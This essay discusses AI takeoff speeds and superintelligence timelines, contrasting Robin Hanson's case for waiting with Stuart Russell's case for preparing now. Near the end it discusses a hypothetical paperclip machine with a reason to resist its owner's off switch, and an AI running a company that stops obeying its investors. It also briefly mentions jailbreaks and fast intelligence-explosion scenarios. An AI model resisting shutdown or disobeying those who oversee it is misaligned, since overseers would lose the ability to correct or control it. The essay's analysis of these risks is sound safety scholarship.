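# Fast and slow AI takeoff, and whether it is safe to plan on superintelligence being 100 years away

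## When superintelligence might come, and how quickly AI might reach it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No such system exists today. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off rapid further improvement. Some people think superintelligence is a century or more away and conclude that preparing for it can wait. Others think it may come within decades or years, or that even if it is far off, it could arrive too suddenly for anyone to handle.

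The wait for superintelligence has two parts. One runs from today to artificial general intelligence (AGI, or human-level AI), meaning AI that can do roughly what a competent human can across cognitive work. The other runs from AGI to superintelligence, and writers on the subject call it the takeoff. The date of superintelligence is the sum:

date of superintelligence = date of AGI + length of the takeoff

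A hundred-year wait for superintelligence, from 2026 to 2126, could consist of 94 years of progress towards AGI and a six-year takeoff, or of 20 years to AGI and an 80-year takeoff. Two people who both expect superintelligence in 2126 can therefore disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive and how long the takeoff will last.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, recalls that a decade ago people argued over whether AGI was more than a century away or might come in twenty years. Now even relative sceptics of the danger often expect something they call AGI within ten years. Cotra suspects that many of the unworried still expect a long wait, but after AGI rather than before it, because they think AI will take a very long time to change the physical world. She thinks some of them expect no takeoff at all, and believe that AI that did the intellectual work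 of scientists would speed research up modestly, or merely stop it from slowing down. She adds that the timing of AGI and the speed of takeoff are probably linked, so someone who expects a slower takeoff should usually expect AGI later as well.

### Where a takeoff starts and ends

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage (2015) describes superintelligence, its central term, as a system that vastly exceeds human levels of intelligence in virtually all areas. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, measure the takeoff from the first near-human-level AI to one that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. They also allow a different endpoint, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work.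 The two endpoints could be years apart, since firms and governments may be slow to adopt AI even after it exceeds human abilities.

The starting point of a takeoff, AGI, is no more clearly defined. Cotra complains that people often water down the definition, and that those who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to be using a weaker one. A weaker definition makes AGI arrive sooner and the takeoff look longer, without changing when superintelligence arrives. Forecasts of "AGI soon, slow takeoff" and "AGI later, fast takeoff" can therefore describe the same course of events.

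Bostrom sorted takeoffs into three classes by length. As Katja Grace summarizes them in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), part of an online reading group on his book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He sorted them this way because the length determines which responses are feasible. Over decades a government can pass a law, see it fail and pass a better one, but in a takeoff lasting days people can rely only on what they set up beforehand.

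A textbook from CeSIA, the French Centre for AI Safety, illustrates this with jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. When someone finds a jailbreak now, developers patch it in the next version of the model. They could keep doing this in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they might have to patch every jailbreak before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely afterwards.

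Cotton-Barratt and Ord draw the lines differently from Bostrom. They count months, weeks or days as fast and years or decades as slow, so they would call a three-year takeoff slow, while Bostrom would call it moderate. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, says the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. A planner needs to know whether institutions can respond while the takeoff is under way. By that standard, a takeoff lasting anywhere from days to about a year is fast, and one lasting many years or decades is slow. Two or three years is harder to classify, because a legislature might pass one serious law in that time but would have little chance to correct it.

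### Three imaginary timelines

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander put dates to these classes in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers based loosely on Bostrom's book. He illustrates the slow takeoff with a stretched IQ scale on which rats score 10, chimpanzees 30, a "village idiot" 60, the average human 100 and Einstein 200. (He stresses that IQ does not work like this.) Computers start at the level of a rat in 2020 and gain two points a year. They match the average human in 2070 and Einstein in 2120, and by 2190 they are as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond the village idiot. At two points a year, they would reach each level about five years earlier than he says, but this does not affect his argument.

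In this scenario, people have plenty of time to prepare. They notice the trend well before 2050 and can see AI as smart as an average human coming twenty years ahead. After 2070, some humans remain smarter than the machines for another fifty years and can test them, reprogram them and build institutions around them. Alexander thinks the danger deserves attention now, but he concedes that in this case "there would be little point in planning now", since the people of 2070 would have far more resources to plan with.

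He then argues that the scale biases the result. Evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like animals to chimpanzees and only about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans, while the gap between an average person and Einstein is ordinary variation within one species. He therefore redraws the scale so that Einstein scores 100, the average human 98 and the village idiot 90, while chimpanzees move up to 60 and rats to 30. Computers still start at rat level in 2020 and gain two points a year.

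| Level the computers reach | First scale | Redrawn scale |
|---|---|---|
| Rat | 2020 | 2020 |
| Chimpanzee | 2035 | 2035 |
| "Village idiot" | 2050 | 2050 |
| Average human | 2070 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 2120 | 2055 |
| As far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond the "village idiot" | 2190 | 2060 |

AGI comes only sixteen years earlier on the redrawn scale, but the takeoff shrinks from 120 years to six. Computers improve at the same steady pace in both columns, without a burst of self-improvement. The dates differ only because the two scales assume different widths for the range of human intelligence. Nobody knows how to measure that width for machines, though one guess is based on how long evolution took to cross the range. Alexander's concession about planning holds only in the left-hand column. In the right-hand column, people who waited for average-human AI before starting to plan would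 have one year until Einstein-level AI and six until superintelligence.

Alexander's moderate timeline is more abrupt. AI makes academically interesting gains from 2020 on, and by 2047 some systems seem to have vaguely human-like abilities at the level of a young child. Late in 2065 they are still less intelligent than a smart adult, but in 2066 they are far smarter than Einstein. Alexander took these dates from the history of the board game Go and added fifty years to each. In 1997 the best Go program, Handtalk, beat an eleven-year-old child who had given it a large head start. As late as September 2015, by his account, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an eighteen-time world champion, by four games to one. The history of Go shows that a program can cross the human range quickly in one skill, but not whether the same would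 happen across all cognitive work, which requires thousands of different skills.

For the fast takeoff Alexander gives no dates, only a duration: from below human level to far above it in days or weeks.

None of these dates is a forecast, and later events have made the early ones look odd. According to a later editor's note on the *Superintelligence FAQ*, GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored better than 89 per cent of humans on the American university entrance test, the law school admission test and the bar exam. It is hard to place such a system on a single line from rat to Einstein when it still fails at things a child finds easy. The timelines are useful because their arithmetic separates the date of AGI from the length of the takeoff.

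### Two meanings of "slow"

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* that AI takeoff would be "slow", meaning that AI weaker than AGI would transform the economy before AGI arrived. His proposed test was whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. "Gradual" is a clearer word than "slow", because such a takeoff has no sudden jump but could still be over in a few years.

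In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander reports the researcher Tom Davidson's estimates for such a path. Davidson predicts about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. People including Alexander had called this the slow scenario, but Davidson considers that name a mistake, and Bostrom would have called it moderate.

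In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, the LessWrong writer Raemon admits to having long assumed that a slow takeoff took more calendar time than a fast one. Raemon expects policymakers to make the same mistake and hear "slow" as "there is plenty of time", and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. A smooth path may even reach superintelligence earlier, because people use AI to help develop AI throughout, whereas on a sharp path that help arrives only near the end. This is consistent with Cotra's remark that slower takeoffs go with later AGI, because she is talking about how long a takeoff lasts and Raemon about whether it has jumps.

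Specialists disagree about whether slow takeoff means a large impact sooner or later. Christiano wrote that it seems to mean AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who expects an abrupt takeoff, called that phrasing disingenuous in a discussion that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later published. He objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact to come later, counting from the present. Each of them has a point. Christiano's claim holds if the date of superintelligence is fixed, since a gradual path then brings more upheaval in the years before it. Yudkowsky counts from today instead, and objects that the date of superintelligence can't be treated as fixed because it depends on the very question in dispute.

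### What makes a planning assumption safe

Every plan assumes something about when superintelligence will arrive. A planning horizon is the date before which a planner assumes it will not arrive, so a planner with a 100-year horizon in 2026 acts as if there will be no superintelligence before 2126.

A planning assumption is safe if it does little harm when it proves false, whether or not it is likely to be true. An engineer who designs a bridge for heavier lorries than will probably ever cross it is making an assumption that is likely false but quite safe, because the error only adds some extra steel. Designing for the average lorry would be unsafe, even if that assumption held on most days. Judging a 100-year horizon therefore means checking both how likely it is that superintelligence is that far away and what happens to the planner if it comes sooner.

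The damage depends on both parts of the sum. In the table below, "near" means AGI arrives within a few decades, and "far" means it arrives in about a century or later. In every cell, the planner has assumed that superintelligence is 100 years away and has put the work off.

| | Fast takeoff (days to about a year) | Slow takeoff (many years or decades) |
|---|---|---|
| AGI near | Superintelligence arrives decades ahead of the plan. The planner has prepared nothing and has no time to start. | AGI comes as a surprise, but the planner has years or decades to do the work late, with real systems to study. |
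| AGI far | The horizon holds. The planner's successors are safe only if they finish the work before AGI appears. | The horizon holds, and the people alive at the time can do most of the work during the takeoff. |

The top left cell holds the worst outcome, because a planner with a 100-year horizon would face an intelligence explosion unprepared. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, even people who had prepared would have to make decisions far faster than human institutions are designed to, with no room for extended deliberation or slow trial and error.

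If AGI is near and takeoff is slow, the planner may still be right about superintelligence. If AGI came in 2050 and the takeoff lasted eighty years, superintelligence would arrive in 2130, just beyond the horizon. If the takeoff lasted thirty years, superintelligence would arrive almost half a century before the horizon, but the planner would have thirty years of notice. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think such a period would be very valuable. Safety researchers would know what kind of system they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable, and public concern might increase the total amount of work hundreds of times over. They offer these figures as rough guesses, without a calculation. The reassurance also depends on what "slow" means. A takeoff that is slow only in Christiano's sense, gradual but over in three or four years, leaves the planner much closer to the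 left-hand column.

Alexander's concession belongs in the bottom right cell, where a planner who waits loses little. The bottom left is riskier than it looks, because people who are right about the date can still start too late. Sceptics used to compare worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Alexander worked through the comparison. Suppose a hundred colonists land on a planet that can support ten billion, double their number every twenty years, and agree to think about overpopulation once they are three-quarters of the way to the limit. Alexander says they would reach that point after 458 years, though at this rate of doubling it would take about 523. They would then have about eight years before the planet was full.

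## The case that superintelligence is a century away and preparation can wait

The Mars comparison comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had built AI systems at Google and was by then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". The robotics site Robohub (2015) shared the interview under the same title. Ng granted that Mars might be crowded and polluted in a few hundred years, and that people might be dying as a result. He said AI might also turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was too far away for him to know how to work on it productively. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he repeated the comparison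 a year later at a conference in San Francisco.

Ng was claiming both that the danger is far off and that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. He based the first claim on machine translation. The systems of 2015 had read more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that humans learn very differently and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. That is a reason to think an idea was missing, but we can't tell from it how long the idea would take to find. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and former AI researcher, has defended both claims at much greater length and put numbers on the first.

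### Hanson's dates

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that in September 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. One of his interviewers, Bergal (2019), noted that AI researchers were estimating about 50 years, and thought Hanson's longer timeline explained a lot of his disagreement with people who worry about AI risk.

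The magazine Return later asked several people when the chance of AGI would reach 50 per cent, defining AGI as a machine that matches or exceeds most humans in every intellectual domain. Hanson, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, answered roughly 2150. His answer is undated but probably from 2021 or 2022, because he mentions the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as demonstrations then in the news. He allowed for wide uncertainty around 2150 but was "pretty sure" that AGI would not come within thirty years, and offered to bet on it.

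All these dates are for AGI, and Hanson expects more change in the five years after it than in the previous three hundred. He thinks that once human-level AI is as cheap to rent as a human worker, the world economy could double every few months instead of every fifteen years. A typical factory already produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. Factories can't multiply that fast today because they need human workers, who take decades to grow up, but they could produce AI workers along with everything else. Almost all of the long wait Hanson predicts therefore comes before AGI, and anyone who delays preparing because of his forecast may not have time to finish afterwards.

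### Five per cent in twenty years

Hanson worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA until 1993. In 2012 he went back to a conference on probability in AI and asked himself how far the field had come. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that in twenty years it had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance from where it started to human-level ability, without noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in twenty years and keeps the same pace, then

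years left = 20 × (1 − *f*) / *f*

At 10 per cent this gives 180 years, and at 5 per cent 380. Counting from 2012, that puts human-level AI between 2192 and 2392. Hanson concluded more loosely that it would take at least a century, and maybe a great many. Over the next five years he asked specialists he met the same question and added their answers to the post. The last column below applies the formula to some of those answers.

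| Researcher and subfield | Year asked | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boi Faltings, constraint satisfaction | 2013 | Already past human level | 0 |
| Claire Cardie, natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Henry Kautz, language | 2016 | 10% | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 380 |
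| Jeff Legault, robotics | 2016 | 5% | 380 |
| Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Thore Husfeldt, human-understandable explanation | 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

Hanson asked people to judge progress in their field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, because with hindsight anyone can define an area in which progress was great. That precaution is sensible, but the approach also assumes that each subfield advances separately and has its own amount of progress left to make. This would be misleading if one general learning method improved many subfields at once.

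The bigger weakness is the assumption that the pace stays constant. A summary of the answers in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* mentions only one researcher who saw acceleration, but the accompanying table lists four. The last three people to comment on the pace, in 2015 and 2016, all reported acceleration within the previous five years. If the pace doubled every twenty years, a field that started with 5 per cent would have about 66 years left instead of 380.

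The estimate also depends on whose responses are counted. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same method to a 2016 survey of AI experts. All the responses together gave 36 years, while those from people with at least twenty years in their subfield gave 142 years, or 2162. Hanson would presumably trust the more experienced group, whose date is close to his own. But 67 per cent of the survey's respondents said progress was accelerating, and if they are right, assuming a constant pace overstates the wait. More recently, Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters had underestimated progress over the preceding eighteen months.

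Hanson told AI Impacts that researchers asked for a date typically answer 40 or 50 years, but that their answers change with the wording of the question. When a survey asked when most people would lose their jobs, researchers gave dates about twice as far off as for computers that could do nearly everything. He explains this with construal-level theory, a psychological theory that people grow confident in simple stories about distant things and neglect the details. A researcher who has worked on one problem for twenty years remembers every obstacle that remains, so Hanson trusts a report of past progress more than a guess about the future.

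The inconsistency shows that some of the survey answers are wrong, but not that the longer timelines are right. Hanson also says that past experience is a good guide only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay broadly the same, so his extrapolation is of little use if deep learning (training large neural networks, the method behind today's AI) has changed them.

### The demonstrations of 1983

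Hanson distrusts excitement about AI partly because of his own experience. In 1983, he says, he was a 25-year-old physics graduate student who read about dramatic new AI demonstrations and concluded that machines would soon exceed humans at most thinking. He quit school, moved to Silicon Valley and did AI research for nine years. He says similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950, and each time many people thought human-level AI was imminent. Our minds feel simple to us because introspection shows so little of their complexity, which makes us bad judges of how far away human-level AI is.

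He told AI Impacts that people in the 1960s thought a machine able to play chess could surely do anything. An experienced researcher looking at AlphaGo, however, can list the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier than real-world tasks.

This history is a good reason to discount one's own amazement, but it doesn't help much in predicting when AGI will arrive, because the decade before AGI will presumably have amazing demonstrations too. Hanson would rather track spending. The economy spends far more on human workers than on machines, far more on machines than on computers, and far more on computers than on AI. When he wrote, AI's share was very low and rising very slowly, and he thought the time to worry about AI displacing humans would come once that share was high. But firms may be slow to adopt AI, so the rise in AI's share could come too late to serve as an early warning.

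### Why lumpiness decides whether to wait

Even a distant problem might deserve work now, so Hanson needs a further argument for waiting. For AI Impacts, he set out an economist's default that it makes sense to wait on most problems until they appear in some substantial form, unless there is a special reason to act early. By then, he argues, people will know more and saved resources will have grown.

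Hanson accepts that one argument for preparing now would be valid if its premise were true. In their debates, Yudkowsky argued that AI could appear suddenly in one place, fully formed and beyond anyone's influence, a scenario known as "foom". Only work done beforehand would then help, and since nobody could predict the moment, people would have to start now. Hanson gives this scenario some probability, but less than Yudkowsky does, because he doubts that AI progress will be so "lumpy", meaning that it comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps.

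He illustrates its importance with two cases in which the average wait for AI is two centuries. If AI depended on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance would be 1 in 200 every year. Hanson concedes that half a per cent for next year alone is "pretty high". Compounded, it comes to about 14 per cent within thirty years and 39 per cent within a hundred, which would be a disaster for a planner with a 100-year horizon. If AI depended on a great many small advances, the lucky and unlucky ones would largely cancel out. The wait would then be two centuries give or take perhaps 10 per cent, and the same planner would almost certainly be right.

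Hanson cites several kinds of evidence that progress comes mostly in small steps. Most academic papers get few citations, and the most-cited ones account for a relatively small fraction of the total, which he says is true in every field. Studies of innovation find many small improvements and only occasionally a bigger one. He recalls a record of the best locomotive in service at each date since about 1800, in which the largest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. Big insights also tend to need many smaller ones before they work, which makes progress smoother still. He expects intelligence to follow the same pattern and to be a large collection of fairly specific tools, with no simple essence to discover.

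Citations are the weakest part of the evidence when applied to AI. Hanson admits that one might expect lumpiness to vary by field, and that in some more fundamental sense it may. Mathematics has a few very powerful core results, yet its citations follow the same distribution as those of other fields. The pattern may therefore reflect how academics cite each other more than the size of the advances.

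He grants that AlphaGo's jump in ability looks like a lump, but cites an analysis in which AlphaGo was off the trend over time but on the trend for the computing power devoted to Go. This supports his view that no single insight caused the jump, but it doesn't help planners much. They have to worry about dates, and a sudden increase in computing power can produce a sudden jump in ability.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) uses evidence from AI itself to argue that progress is smooth. Scaling laws relate a language model's error to the computing power and data used to train it, and El Louadi reports that they have held across more than six orders of magnitude without an inflection point. His graph of the "observed" error up to 2025 is weaker evidence than it looks, because he calculated the line from the growth in computing power using a scaling law, so it could not have shown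 a break even if one had occurred. The scaling laws themselves do support Hanson's view, at least for error rates, though a small fall in error might still bring a large gain in what a model can do.

Hanson's account of human evolution allows for small steps to produce an abrupt result. He thinks human brains differ from chimpanzee brains by modest improvements in observing, imitating and controlling fine movements, with no new overall architecture. Together these improvements crossed a threshold that let people accumulate culture, and humans took off.

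Smooth progress would narrow the spread of dates around an average, but it wouldn't establish the average, which comes from the twenty-year extrapolation. If the true average were forty years, smooth progress would make AGI in about forty years almost certain, and a plan that assumed a hundred years would almost certainly be wrong.

### Concrete designs and the year 1000

Hanson's next reason for waiting is that people rarely solve a problem in the abstract before they have a system to look at. He told AI Impacts that nuclear engineers consider everything that could go wrong with a plant, and every pair of things, and change the design accordingly, but they need a design before they can ask what happens if a particular pipe bursts. He also argues that most technologies go wrong on a small scale first. Car crashes are frequent, local and small, so people could wait for real ones before working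 out how to deal with them. Hanson accepts that some problems would arrive too late to fix, but considers them unusual.

Hanson's interviewers suggested that AGI might closely resemble today's neural networks, in which case the concrete designs already exist. Hanson didn't object to safety research on that assumption, but he thought it unlikely that such techniques would produce broad human-level AI within twenty years. In his later answer, he still guessed that brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain, was slightly more likely than a language model to reach human-level AI first. Someone who now thinks language models are the likelier route can accept his argument about designs and still conclude that the work should start. Hanson also approves of fixing problems that present systems have, such as deepfakes and automated hacking, and patching jailbreaks seems to qualify.

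He objects more strongly to building a field of AI safety researchers in advance, which he compares to asking people in the year 1000 to found a field for studying nuclear war or invasions of privacy by the police. He argues that a field is worth building when the time it takes to build roughly matches the time until people need it, and he calls it "crazy" to be off by a factor of ten. The test is reasonable, but his example exaggerates the mismatch. People in 1000 were more than nine centuries early for nuclear weapons. If a research field takes thirty years to mature and AGI is a century away, the mismatch is a factor of about three.

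### What Hanson would do now

Hanson thinks some effort is always warranted, because someone has to know the subject well enough to keep checking whether it is time to start. He told AI Impacts that ten people might be enough for this and a hundred probably would be. He is more bothered that AI risk takes up the attention of the few people who think seriously about the future. He would like to see a book on twenty future scenarios, with one chapter on AI risk.

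He also worries that false alarms will make people doubt real warnings. Enthusiasts have been announcing the age of space colonization for fifty years, and he suspects people will be slow to believe it when it does arrive. A hundred thousand fans make it much harder for a hundred cautious experts on AI risk to keep their credibility.

The most direct evidence that would change his mind is a single large innovation that greatly improved a system's performance. He suggests an experiment in which researchers build AI systems with different architectures, vary the effort that goes into each, and measure how much the architecture matters. A difference of 10 per cent would not change his view, but a factor of 100 would mean that one team could suddenly leap ahead of everyone else. The discovery of a major architectural difference between human and other primate brains would also shift his view.

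To judge when AI is getting close, Hanson would track how far machines have taken over existing jobs. He has studied twenty years of automation ratings for about 800 American occupations. The features that predict which jobs are automated hardly changed in that time, and changes in automation had almost no effect on wages or the number of workers. He would also have experts keep lists of the problems AI still can't handle. In 2019 he said it might already be time to set up a tracking system of this kind, which would alert people when they should start building a field. The alert would have to come before AGI by at least as long as the field takes to build, so even a planner who agrees with Hanson on everything else needs to know how long preparation takes.

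## The case for starting now even if superintelligence is distant

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, answered Ng's remark about Mars by asking how long the preparation would take. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he explains that people build AI by giving a machine a fixed objective to pursue. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so the objective always leaves something out, and the omission does more harm as the machine becomes more powerful. Social media algorithms built to maximize clicks, for example, already learn to manipulate users' preferences. Russell thinks researchers will have to rebuild the foundations of AI to fix this, and will need to finish before superintelligence arrives.

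The right time to start therefore depends on when the problem will arrive and on how long people will need to prepare a solution and put it into practice:

latest safe start = arrival date − lead time

The time needed to prepare includes the years researchers take to find a solution and the years companies and governments take to adopt it. If superintelligence arrives in 2126, thirty years of preparation can wait until 2096, but a hundred years of preparation has to start in 2026.

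Russell illustrates this with a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. He says the world would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because we can't know in advance how much time we need. The collision date is exact and was fifty years off when he wrote, so the only reason to hurry is that we don't know how long the work will take.

### Russell's own date

In a passage of his book quoted in Hanson's 2020 review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, Russell puts superintelligence about eighty years away, or about 2099 counting from 2019, and calls this considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's estimate. He wrote that superintelligence could arrive quite suddenly if it needed just one more conceptual breakthrough, but he thought it needed several, so he was fairly confident of some breathing space. He told the journalist Fortson that it was 70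 or 80 years away, and admitted that he was probably wrong.

Russell's argument doesn't require a fast takeoff either. Alexander's review of *Human Compatible* points out that it only requires that technology keep advancing until machines become smarter than people. But a fast takeoff would bring the deadline forward. Russell warns that if an intelligence explosion began before people could control machines only slightly smarter than themselves, they would have no time left. In that case, the arrival date in the rule has to be the date of AGI.

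The book also contains a joke with a vaguer date. As TIME retells it, a superior alien civilization emails humanity that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic out-of-office reply. The reply is absurd even though the message gives no exact date and doesn't describe the aliens.

The arrival of superintelligence in 2099 would justify starting preparation in 2019 only if preparation takes eighty years, and Russell never shows that it does. His case for starting at once has to rest on uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive and how long preparation will take.

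### How uncertainty brings the start forward

If a planner's best guesses are that superintelligence will arrive in 2126 and that preparation will take forty years, the rule gives a start in 2086. But the planner might be unsure of both numbers. In this example, superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in 2066, 2126 or 2186, and preparation is equally likely to take twenty, forty or sixty years, whatever the arrival date. The table shows the latest safe start in each case.

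| | 20 years' preparation | 40 years' preparation | 60 years' preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival in 2066 | 2046 | 2026 | 2006 |
| Arrival in 2126 | 2106 | 2086 | 2066 |
| Arrival in 2186 | 2166 | 2146 | 2126 |

If only the lead time is uncertain, the middle row applies, and a planner who wants to be ready in every case has to start in 2066 instead of 2086. If only the arrival date is uncertain, the middle column applies, and the planner has to start in 2026. If both are uncertain, starting in 2086 is too late in four of the nine cases. Starting in 2026 is too late in only one, where the work should have begun in 2006.

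The average arrival date is 2126 throughout, and the average lead time is forty years. The start date moves earlier because starting too late is worse than starting too early. If starting ten years too early were as bad as starting ten years too late, the planner could stay with 2086. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone can expect superintelligence in a century and still have reason to begin now. A sceptic has to dispute how much early work costs and how much it achieves.

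### Overpopulation on Mars, recalculated

Alexander's Martian colonists make the same mistake as the planner who waits for the problem to look close. A hundred people who double their number every twenty years grow according to

population after *t* years = 100 × 2^(*t*/20)

The population has to grow a hundred-million-fold to reach the limit of 10 billion, which takes about 26.6 doublings, or 531 years. Alexander's figure of 458 years to three-quarters full would fit a planet with room for roughly 1 billion. The error hardly affects his point, because at this doubling time, going from three-quarters full to full takes about eight years on a planet of any size.

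Under the lead-time rule, if the colonists need forty years to prepare, they have to start two doublings before the limit, when Mars is a quarter full. If they need a century, they have to start five doublings before it, when Mars is about 3 per cent full. Even if they needed a century, they could have ignored the problem for the first 430 years, so Ng's attitude would have been right for most of the colony's history. The colonists can also count themselves and know how many people Mars will hold. Nobody has a comparable count for AI, so it is hard to tell whether the world is in the equivalent of year 50 or year 500.

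Russell objects to the comparison for another reason. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments already put huge resources into making AI more capable. He thinks a closer analogy would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

### Hanson's reply

Russell's *Human Compatible* approvingly quotes Alexander's joke that sceptics and believers both want a couple of bright people to start on the problem and both oppose panic. Hanson begins his review of the book by objecting that Russell wants far more than that. Russell wants AI and related fields to stop building machines that optimize simple objectives, as a satnav minimizes travel time, and instead build machines that use data on what humans have done to infer what all humans want. Hanson calls this a huge and expensive change, and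 thinks Russell has come nowhere near justifying it.

He then argues that we know too little to choose the right change. Future AI might, as the researcher Eric Drexler has suggested, consist of many small services, none of which acts on a global scale. He would wait for concrete designs here too.

He rejects the asteroid comparison because astronomers who predict an impact know what is coming and when. With AI, he says, we have heard only that a "thing" will "interact" with us at some future time. He expects that we will slowly learn more, and will know a lot more a decade before it happens. He compares our position to hearing about the abstract possibility of nuclear weapons in 1500, when nobody could have done much about it. In such cases, he argues, it is usually best to gather general resources and wait.

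In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson adds that money invested now, rather than spent on analysis, will pay for far more analysis later. At a real return of 3 per cent a year, a dollar grows to more than ten in eighty years. But researchers' pay would probably rise too. If it rose by 2 per cent a year, the same investment would buy only about twice as much of their time. Some preparation also takes years, however much anyone spends on it.

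Hanson's decade of better knowledge is enough only if the remaining work takes less than a decade. Some of what Russell wants would take decades, he told Fortson, even if people started now. He said a world in which machines do most of the work would need new research into what makes a life fulfilling, followed by new training, professions and credentials.

### What early action on nuclear weapons achieved

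Hanson's nuclear example is extreme because 1500 was 445 years before the first bomb, so later attempts to act early are a fairer test. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* looks for cases in which people acted on a new kind of danger at least fifteen years before they expected it, using a remedy specific to that danger and with little chance to learn from feedback. It lists four that fit reasonably well, all concerning nuclear weapons: H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* and three efforts by the physicist Leo Szilard.

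In 1934 Szilard secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction, eleven years before the first bomb. MIRI's *New report* (2015), an AI-risk research institute's summary of a study by Katja Grace, says it is unclear whether he wanted to keep the technology secret or bring it to the military's attention, and that the patent did neither. He later persuaded many physicists to withhold sensitive results. That effort largely ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to suppress a paper on neutron emission that led several powers to start weapons programmes. Szilard probably slowed the German project somewhat, but it fell far behind the American one for other reasons. In 1939 he and Einstein warned President Roosevelt. The warning led to a committee, but the committee does not seem to have caused the American programme to speed up later.

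This record supports Hanson. Szilard was right about the physics and the danger, yet his early, targeted efforts achieved little. But the search deliberately left out basic research and general capacity building, so we can't tell from it whether they would have worked better.

It also casts doubt on how much a decade of better knowledge would help. Szilard had a decade's notice, but according to AI Impacts, other scientists mostly took no interest in his concern for at least five years, partly because the physics seemed speculative. If most people use only half the notice they get, ten years' notice will lead to only about five years of preparation.

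### Work that can start without a design

Engineers need a design before they can ask what happens when a certain part fails, as Hanson says, but Russell's theoretical work needs much less, because he has already identified the feature he thinks makes AI dangerous, the fixed objective. His alternative is a machine that treats its owner's commands as evidence of what the owner wants. Alexander's *Book Review* gives the example of a machine told to make paperclips that starts to turn its owner's dog into them. The owner shouts and lunges for the off switch. A powerful machine that only wanted paperclips would have a reason to resist, but one that was unsure what its owner wanted would take the lunge as a sign that it was doing something wrong and let the owner switch it off.

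Researchers can work this out without knowing what hardware the machine runs on, but they soon reach harder problems. Suppose the owner values paperclips at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. A machine that never considered such a difference could not learn it, while one that considered every conceivable pattern could learn only what the owner wanted at one particular moment. Russell admits that no working AI solves this. His theory shows that some work can start early and that the lead time may be long. If AI turns out to consist of Drexler's narrow services, however, much of that theory may apply to a problem that never arises.

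Work on institutions depends even less on the design. Forethought argues that some solutions are feasible only before an intelligence explosion, including agreements to share power after AGI and reforms of slow-moving institutions. People may find it easier to agree to share power while nobody knows who will end up with it. Procedures take time even in an emergency. During the Covid pandemic, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. Forethought suggests this may have been partly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least fifteen days ahead.

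Hanson doubts that AI needs many new institutions. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he imagines a taxi firm whose scheduling AI stops sending cars where passengers want them. The firm would soon notice and replace it. He compares an AI that runs a company and stops obeying its investors to a coup by human managers, which he says societies already know how to handle. Liability insurance, he suggests, could cover damage to outsiders. He is describing a future in which many suppliers sell similar systems that improve gradually. If one system could suddenly overpower its competitors, insurance would be of little use.

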